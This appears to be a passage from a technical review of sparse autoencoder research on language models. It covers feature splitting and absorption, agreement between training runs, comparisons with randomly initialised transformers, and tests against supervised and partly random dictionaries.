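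The team looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 autoencoder. It rebuilt each direction from about four of the 2,304 directions in a new dictionary. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

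These explanations were also informative for latents outside the chosen examples. For each of 1,000 random latents, the team gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the latent's components and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It was right 73% of the time, while guessing would be right 20% of the time. The components also resembled latents from an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary of similar size, and replacing the components with those latents made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

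The results suggest that many latents in large dictionaries have simpler parts, but these parts explain only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the listed concepts do not fully account for "Einstein". The explanation Bricken and colleagues gave for clusters could also apply to the overlap. "Einstein" and "scientist" lead to some of the same predictions, so the model might give them similar directions even if it represents Einstein as a single feature.

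Leask and colleagues concluded that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and advised choosing a size to suit the task. When they used single latents to classify text in eight datasets, the effect of dictionary size varied by dataset. Larger dictionaries tended to do worse in a test of removing one concept without disturbing others.

### Why the penalty rewards combinations

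Even if a model represents "the" and "physics" separately, an L1 penalty can favour a latent for "the" in physics writing. Bricken and colleagues raised this possibility when they found hundreds of latents for "the" in different contexts. In *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, Till (2024) developed it into a general objection.

Suppose a model has two features that often occur together. Their directions are perpendicular, and each has strength 1 when present. If each feature has its own latent, the two latents' activations add up to 2 whenever both features are present. One latent pointing halfway between the two directions can represent the pair with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. This reduces the L1 penalty by 0.59λ without changing the reconstruction.

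An autoencoder with only three latents could use two for features 1 and 2 when they occur alone and the third for the pair, leaving none for feature 3. If λ = 0.2, the error is a plain sum of squares, and we ignore shrinkage, the pair latent lowers the loss by about 0.12 each time features 1 and 2 occur together. Each time feature 3 occurs, the autoencoder fails to reconstruct it, which adds an error of 1 but avoids a penalty of 0.2, so the loss rises by 0.8. The total loss is therefore lower with a latent for the pair than with one for feature 3 if the pair is more than about seven times as common as feature 3.

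Adding a fourth latent would solve the problem in this example. But Till argued that if features 1 and 2 occur in varying proportions, a larger autoencoder might use its extra latents for different mixtures of the two. He suggested that the splitting Anthropic saw could come from such mixtures, with larger dictionaries learning increasingly specific combinations. The model itself might have only separate features for "the", mathematics and topology.

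### A toy experiment and the replies

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the idea with four invented features in two groups, like two colours and two shapes. Each data point had one feature from each group. A small network stored the four features in two dimensions, with the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. Autoencoders trained on this network mostly learned the diagonals, which represent colour-shape pairs. Changing the learning rate or the L1 coefficient did not reliably prevent this. Some autoencoders still learned pairs when the data was changed so that 75% of the points contained only one feature.

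Commenters objected that the autoencoder receives no information about which directions the researchers consider the true ones. In one version of the experiment, the two features in a pair always had equal strength, so every point lay on a diagonal. Anders agreed that the pairs were the real features of that data.

In another version, the strengths varied independently and the points filled a square. The L1 penalty still favours the diagonals. If the square extends one unit from the centre in each direction, the activations add up to 1 on average with latents along the axes, and about 0.94 with latents along the diagonals. This supports Till's point about the penalty, but the advantage is small and depends on having equal numbers of features and pairs. Ten colours and ten shapes would give 20 features but 100 pairs, each much rarer than the features that make it up. Anders and colleagues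 expected autoencoders to recover the separate features in such cases.

Logan Riggs Smith pointed out that Conjecture's larger synthetic experiment had succeeded even though some features tended to occur together. Anders replied that the experiment's scores were averages over all features, which could hide failures on a few that almost always occur together.

As a remedy, Till proposed an extra training term that pushes dictionary directions towards right angles. It did not help in the toy experiment, because the diagonals are also at right angles to each other. One reader tried a version on a one-layer language model, and the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at a similar L0. Related latents therefore may not need such similar directions. But this was a quick test of one model, and it didn't show that the new latents were closer to the model's own features.

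A combined latent may also represent something the model itself uses. If a one-layer model had only separate features for "the" and physics, it could only add their effects on the next token. It would favour words that follow "the" and words common in physics, but could not single out nouns that follow "the" in physics. A dedicated feature for "the" in physics text allows that sharper prediction. Bricken and colleagues thought this was probably part of the explanation, but accepted that the L1 penalty might exaggerate the effect.

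### When a general latent goes silent

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified a related problem, which they call absorption, that occurs even when every feature has a latent. Suppose one feature always accompanies another, as "starts with S" accompanies the word "short". An autoencoder with a latent for each would have to activate both on "short". It can reduce the sparsity penalty by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and leaving the general latent inactive on that word. The reconstruction stays just as accurate, so the training loss doesn't discourage this.

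They first showed it in a toy model with four perpendicular features, using an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When they changed the data so that one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing when both were present, and the direction of the latent for the narrower feature became the sum of the two features' directions. The other two features were unaffected.

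They then found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B. One latent in layer 3 fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short", where a latent for "short" fires instead. The researchers trained a linear classifier to find the direction that represents starting with S, and the "short" latent had a small component in that direction. The component was about a fifth as large as the general latent's, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so the two contributed similar amounts in that direction. Removing the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers took the "starts with S" component out of the latent's direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

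Absorption is worse for interpretation than ordinary splitting. One dictionary split "starts with L" into latents for capital and lowercase letters, which a researcher can easily label and combine. After absorption, the general latent still seems to have one meaning, but its strongest examples don't show its exceptions, so anyone using it to monitor a model would miss those cases.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including ReLU and TopK autoencoders for small Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count was probably too low, because it included only cases where the general latents did not activate at all and one other latent had a much larger effect than the rest. They did not test GPT-2 or Pythia, but autoencoders for those models are trained with the same incentive. Absorption may also explain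 why Anthropic's Arabic latent misses the prefix "al-".

Reducing sparsity only partly solves the problem. In the Gemma dictionaries, first-letter latents missed many words at a low L0, but at a high L0 they fired on many words that didn't start with the right letter. *Sparse but Wrong*, however, argues that there is a measurable correct L0 in between, below which correlated features mix and above which other mixtures appear. Its method found that value in toy models. In language models, small sets of latents also worked best as classifiers at the L0 the method chose.

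### Training the same autoencoder again

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic compared A/1 with a dictionary from their second transformer. For each latent in A/1, they found the latent in the other dictionary whose activations on the same text correlated most strongly with it. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. They also noted that their dictionaries contained a German latent and title-case latents much like those Riggs Smith had found in Pythia. Nanda found a title-case latent in gelu-1l as well, so at least some latents recur across architectures and training texts.

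In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

An algorithm paired the latents in the two dictionaries one-to-one, making the average similarity as high as possible, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents were shared. MCS, which allows several latents to have the same match, gave almost the same result.

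Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in any of the other eight. The trend suggested that some latents would remain unmatched no matter how many runs the researchers added.

The unmatched latents were harder to explain on average, but many were interpretable. For example, one activates on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 in a test of whether a language model could use it to tell which passages activate the latent. The latent it was paired with in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to something else. A single autoencoder will therefore miss some interpretable latents.

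| Comparison | Autoencoders | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, two transformers | ReLU, 4,096 latents | Median activation correlation of 0.72 |
| Leask and colleagues, GPT-2 small | ReLU, same size | 94% of latents with a decoder similarity above 0.7 |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | TopK, 32,768 latents | 42% shared |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 latents | 30% shared |

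Paulo and Belrose traced much of the difference between 94% and 42% to dictionary size and design. Overlap fell as they added latents or allowed more of them to be active at once, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU and gated autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, even at similar sparsity. Many of the early outside dictionaries used ReLU and L1, so they may be more repeatable than the newer designs that reconstruct better. This applies particularly to Bloom's, since Leask and colleagues trained theirs in much the same way.

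More training is unlikely to solve the problem entirely. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee that its features are reproducible. Checking reproducibility therefore requires comparing the latents from several runs, even when reconstruction is good.

High agreement between runs is also limited evidence that latents are meaningful. If the training loss rewards absorption, every run may learn the same misleading latents. Nanda's rare latents shared an encoder direction across seeds, but he could not find any meaning in them.

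### Why both results can be true

A correlation of 0.72 between two latents doesn't mean they represent the same thing. Suppose one latent fires on all base64 text and its closest match in another dictionary fires on half of it. If both are simply on or off, and base64 is rare, their correlation is about

½ / √(1 × ½) ≈ 0.71

Anthropic's median correlation is therefore compatible with two dictionaries that cover the same text but split it differently. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the weaker matches might occur because the dictionaries split features differently or because the two transformers learned different features.

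Paulo and Belrose show that dictionaries trained on the same transformer can differ. They attribute this to the training loss, which has many local minima, so different starting weights can lead to different dictionaries.

In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) learned a map from one model's residual stream to another's, using only a matrix multiplication and a constant shift. They used it to transfer autoencoder weights between models of different sizes, and concluded that small and large models learn highly similar representation spaces. Two models can therefore organise information in much the same way even when two autoencoders trained on the same model divide that information into different latents.

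## Do interpretable features reflect the model or only the text?

Some interpretable latents may reflect only the text. Autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights also learn latents that are easy to explain, many of which respond to a single token. A count of interpretable latents, or a high average automated interpretability score, is therefore weak evidence about what a language model has learned. There is better evidence that some latents respond to patterns beyond a single token and change the model's predictions in ways that fit those patterns.

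### How text alone could produce interpretable latents

The outside researchers either made no comparison or compared their latents with neurons or other directions in the same trained model. Such comparisons can show that an autoencoder found better directions than the alternatives, but not that the language model's training contributed to the result.

Text has structure of its own. Words recur, and some appear mainly in code or in French. A transformer with random weights has learned none of this, but it still turns the same token into a similar vector each time. An autoencoder could learn a latent for that vector, and anyone reading the examples that activate the latent most strongly would see the same token in each and call the latent interpretable.

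### Anthropic's shuffled transformer

To test whether interpretable features reflect the model or only the text, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their trained one-layer transformer. Each matrix kept the same numbers but lost the structure that training had given it. They then trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model.

Many of the sparse autoencoder's latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of a recognisable kind of text, such as LaTeX or code, and the team could not find a sensible interpretation for these latents.

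The shuffled model's latents nevertheless had a higher median automated interpretability score than the real model's. The team traced this to single-token latents, defined as latents whose 20 examples from the top activation range all peaked on the same token. The shuffled model had more of them, and they often fired on the same token even at their weakest activations. Claude can predict such a latent's activations almost perfectly from an explanation like "the word 'file'". A latent for "the" in mathematical writing is harder to predict because Claude has to work out which instances of "the" activate it.

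Among the remaining latents the order was reversed. The real model's latents scored higher, while the shuffled model's did about as badly as neurons.

The human ratings also favoured the real model, partly because of how the team designed the scale. Three of the 14 points depended on whether a latent's interpretation fitted the tokens that the latent made more likely. In a shuffled model those tokens are arbitrary, so even a perfect single-token latent could score at most 11, below the real latents' median of 12. The ratings therefore don't show how much easier the real latents' activations were to interpret.

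Bricken and colleagues concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would. The comparison of latents that aren't tied to one token supports this conclusion, but the overall automated score does not.

### Random versions of Pythia

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream using 100 million tokens, with 64 latents per dimension and 32 active on each token. They compared five versions of each model:

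| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Before training | Pythia's original starting weights | Original starting values |
| Randomised throughout | Random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights | Random, in the same way |
| Randomised except embeddings | Random, in the same way | Trained |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

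The noise control breaks the link between a token and its vector, so its latents should be impossible to explain.

For each autoencoder, a language model wrote explanations of 100 random latents. It then used each explanation to judge whether the marked tokens in a text had activated the latent. The score is the probability of ranking a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

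In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The gap was wider in smaller models such as Pythia-70M, which Cunningham's group had studied, so the result is less damaging to the early reproductions than to work on larger models. However, the paper still describes the scores for Pythia-70M as similar.

The automated score was also insensitive to autoencoder quality. On Pythia-1B, the researchers trained much smaller autoencoders, with only two latents per dimension and four active on each token. Reconstruction was clearly worse, but the automated scores barely changed.

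Heap and colleagues say that Anthropic's automated scores distinguished effectively between random and trained one-layer models. Anthropic's appendix doesn't support this for the activation-based score, since the random model, with shuffled weights, had the higher median.

### What the scores missed

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation spread across different tokens in its strongest examples. This spread increased from layer to layer in trained models. It was usually lower in the random versions and did not grow in the same way, which suggests that their latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

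In random versions of Pythia-6.9B, latents that fired on more kinds of token were generally harder to explain, but the trained model had some latents that fired on many kinds of token and still matched their explanations well. These latents are the hardest to account for if features reflect only the text.

The published examples show how a latent for a word can look like a latent for an idea. In one random version, a latent fires on "Christian" both in "Christian leaders" and in the name of Hans Christian Andersen. Its automated explanation is that it responds to proper nouns and other nouns often related to religion or technology. In the version from before training, a latent fires on "papers". The explanation links it to academic and court documents, but one of its strongest examples is about abrasive papers.

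This matters most for single-word latents in the outside reproductions, such as most of those that Riggs Smith found in Pythia's residual stream. The Pythia paper also reported its best automated scores in the early layers, where Heap and colleagues found that latents were most closely tied to individual tokens. The latents there captured something that random directions do not, but it may have been little more than the identity of the current token.

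### Why random networks have interpretable latents

Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the input is already a sum of a few items from a long list, and that a random network preserves this structure. Suppose x = Dz, where D is a fixed set of directions and z has only a few entries above zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same few entries of z are active, and only the directions have changed. An autoencoder could therefore recover mostly the same items before and after the multiplication. Real networks also apply nonlinear functions, but the researchers found in a small example that the structure remained after those too.

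The other explanation is that a random network makes its inputs look sparser than they were. To test this, the researchers generated synthetic data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, about five of them active at a time, and passed it through a random two-layer network. They did the same with Gaussian noise that had no underlying features. Before the data passed through the network, autoencoders could describe the synthetic data with much sparser activations than the noise at the same accuracy. Afterwards, the difference was slight, apparently because the network had given both a similar sparsity. The team did not determine which explanation matters more in Pythia.

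The paper's claim became narrower after its first version, which appeared in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later version concentrates on the metrics and states that autoencoders may capture information from trained transformers that random ones don't contain. It also cites a study of chess-playing models in which autoencoders extracted meaningful structure much better from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think language may be different because its concepts, unlike many in chess, already occur sparsely in the input.

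### Effects on the model's output

Anthropic's paper raises the worry that interpretable features might reflect only the text, not the model. The best evidence against this is how latents affect the model's output, because the autoencoder's training doesn't use that effect. If a latent that activates on Arabic script also makes Arabic tokens more likely, that training alone can't explain the match.

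In this test, Claude used an explanation of a latent to judge which tokens the latent made more likely. Its median accuracy was 74% for the real model's latents and 50%, no better than guessing, for the shuffled model's.

A latent's weights can exaggerate its importance. Its effect may be too small to matter, for example, or other latents may already have made the same tokens very unlikely. Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic-script latent or fixed it at its maximum and measured the effect on the running model, which guards against this problem. Removing the latent did more harm where it was more active, and the only tokens it had been making less likely were punctuation marks shared with other scripts.

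Comparing effects across the whole vocabulary can make similar latents from different models look different. In the two transformers that Anthropic trained from different random seeds, a pair of latents fired on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects across the vocabulary were negatively correlated. Both strongly raised the probability of the full stop that comes next in the citation. The difference came from tokens that were implausible there, so it probably had little effect on the predictions. When the team weighted each latent's activation by its effect on the token that came next, pairs with similar activations usually had similar weighted values too.

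Some of the outside reproductions tested this by intervening on the model. Cunningham's group edited names in Pythia-410M, and Kissane's group showed that removing an induction latent mainly harmed the predictions it was supposed to help. These experiments are better evidence that the features reflect the model, and not only the text, than the same groups' interpretability scores.

However, a latent can have a sensible effect on the model's output even if the model doesn't use the latent's direction as a single unit. For example, if a model had separate features for Arabic news and Arabic poetry, a latent pointing halfway between them would also make Arabic tokens more likely.

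### A test against supervised dictionaries

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) tested GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task, which Cunningham's group had used with Pythia. Earlier work had identified many of the attention heads involved in completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", and three facts those heads use: the name that should come next (Mary), the repeated name (John) and the order of the two names.

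The team used these facts to build a supervised dictionary. To get the direction for "the next name is Mary", they averaged the activations over all sentences in which that was true and subtracted the average over all sentences. They obtained the other directions in the same way. The dictionary then approximates each activation vector a as

a ≈ average + u(next name) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

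This gives a standard for judging autoencoders, which have to find useful directions without being told the three facts.

They tested three things:

- **Reconstruction.** They replaced the activations with their reconstructions and checked whether the model still preferred the right name. They also removed the reconstructed part and kept the error, which should destroy the ability if the reconstruction contains the relevant information.
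- **Control.** They tried to change one fact, such as Mary to another name, by removing one latent and adding another. The edit succeeded if the model made the same prediction as it did with activations from a sentence in which that fact really was different.
- **Interpretation.** They checked whether each latent fired on a recognisable group of sentences, such as those with a particular name.

The control test also measured how much of the reconstruction an edit replaced. Without this measurement, an autoencoder could score well by using a separate latent for each combination of names and word order. Swapping one of these latents would change the prediction but overwrite all three facts when the aim was to change only one.

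The ReLU autoencoders trained on the task's sentences passed the reconstruction tests, but those trained on general text from OpenWebText did not. In the control test, the ReLU autoencoders trained on the task were much worse than the supervised dictionary, and letting them change more latents helped only slightly. Those trained on OpenWebText did even worse. Gated autoencoders and especially TopK ones were competitive with the supervised dictionary when trained on the task's sentences. They did best when the search could choose any active latents, including those whose interpretations didn't fit the edit.

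Many latents had clear interpretations, including some in the autoencoders trained on general text. The team measured how well each interpretation matched its latent using the F1 score, which combines the share of the latent's activations that fit the interpretation with the share of fitting cases in which the latent fires. A latent that fired in 80% of the sentences with Mary as the next name, and nowhere else, would score about 0.89. Many latents scored above 0.8.

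Most of the early reproductions used ReLU autoencoders trained on general text. In these results, that combination produced interpretable latents but did worst at changing the model's behaviour precisely. The newer designs' success doesn't show that they would do as well after training on general text, because the task's sentences follow a few templates and contain little besides the names.

Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that they themselves chose the three facts. An autoencoder might divide the same information in another useful way and score lower as a result. They tried to allow for this by letting the search use whichever latents worked best.

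The control for these edits was an autoencoder whose dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values. It did significantly worse than the autoencoders with trained directions, so those had learned something useful about the model's activations.

### Random dictionaries for trained models

A later test gave random dictionaries much better results. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. They used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, which are larger than the models in most of the reproductions, and trained each autoencoder on 500 million tokens. They compared ordinary training with three alternatives:

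- The dictionary directions stay at their random starting values, but the encoder learns.
- The encoder directions stay random, but the activation thresholds and the dictionary learn.
- The dictionary directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

The paper's headline scores were close:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Restricted training |
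|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying concepts with individual latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these measures are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. The problem is especially serious for automated interpretability, whose scores do not clearly distinguish trained language models from random ones or learned dictionaries from partly random ones.

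But none of these autoencoders was completely random. A direction of length one with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point still has a component of length 0.6 that training can turn in any direction perpendicular to the starting point. The trained direction can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a useful direction, while a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have about 0.02. Freezing the whole dictionary is stricter, but the encoder can still learn to activate each latent on a consistent kind of text. Automated interpretability scores depend on when a latent fires, not on the direction it adds to the reconstruction, so a random dictionary need not lower them much.

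The results for edits seem to conflict with those of Makelov and colleagues, whose frozen dictionary did much worse. Differences between the tests might explain this. Makelov's group changed only two latents in a small set of sentences, so each latent had to point in a useful direction. Korznikov's autoencoders had between 80 and 320 active latents on each token, which makes it easier for the encoder to combine poor directions into a good reconstruction. Neither study tested this explanation.

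### Good reconstruction without the right features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four recent autoencoder designs on synthetic data. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave every autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct L0. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with a dictionary direction was about 0.8 or higher.

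When all the features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One found only 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in text, every design explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

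Conjecture's early test was more encouraging, but it used only two features per dimension instead of 32. Korznikov's test may also be too hard because the number of active features is a fifth of the number of dimensions, whereas L0 in Bloom's GPT-2 small autoencoders was never more than a tenth. None of the four designs tested was the ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty that most early reproductions used. The failure is still relevant to those reproductions, because it shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations reasonably well while missing nearly all the features that produced them.

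### Are the latents useful?

Researchers can evaluate autoencoders on practical tasks without knowing which features are the true ones. If a latent represents sentiment, for example, it should help to separate positive from negative text. In the comparison above, autoencoders with ordinary training scored only 0.03 higher on such tasks than those with restricted training. Korznikov and colleagues also cite several studies from 2025 in which autoencoders generalised poorly across tasks or performed badly in applications.

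Latents can be meaningful even if they do poorly on such a task. A classifier trained on labelled examples can use any pattern in the activations that separates the labels, whereas an autoencoder learns its directions without any information about the task. But researchers who want to use latents to detect or change something in a model need to compare them with simpler methods, because they can't judge how well a latent will work from a convincing description of it.
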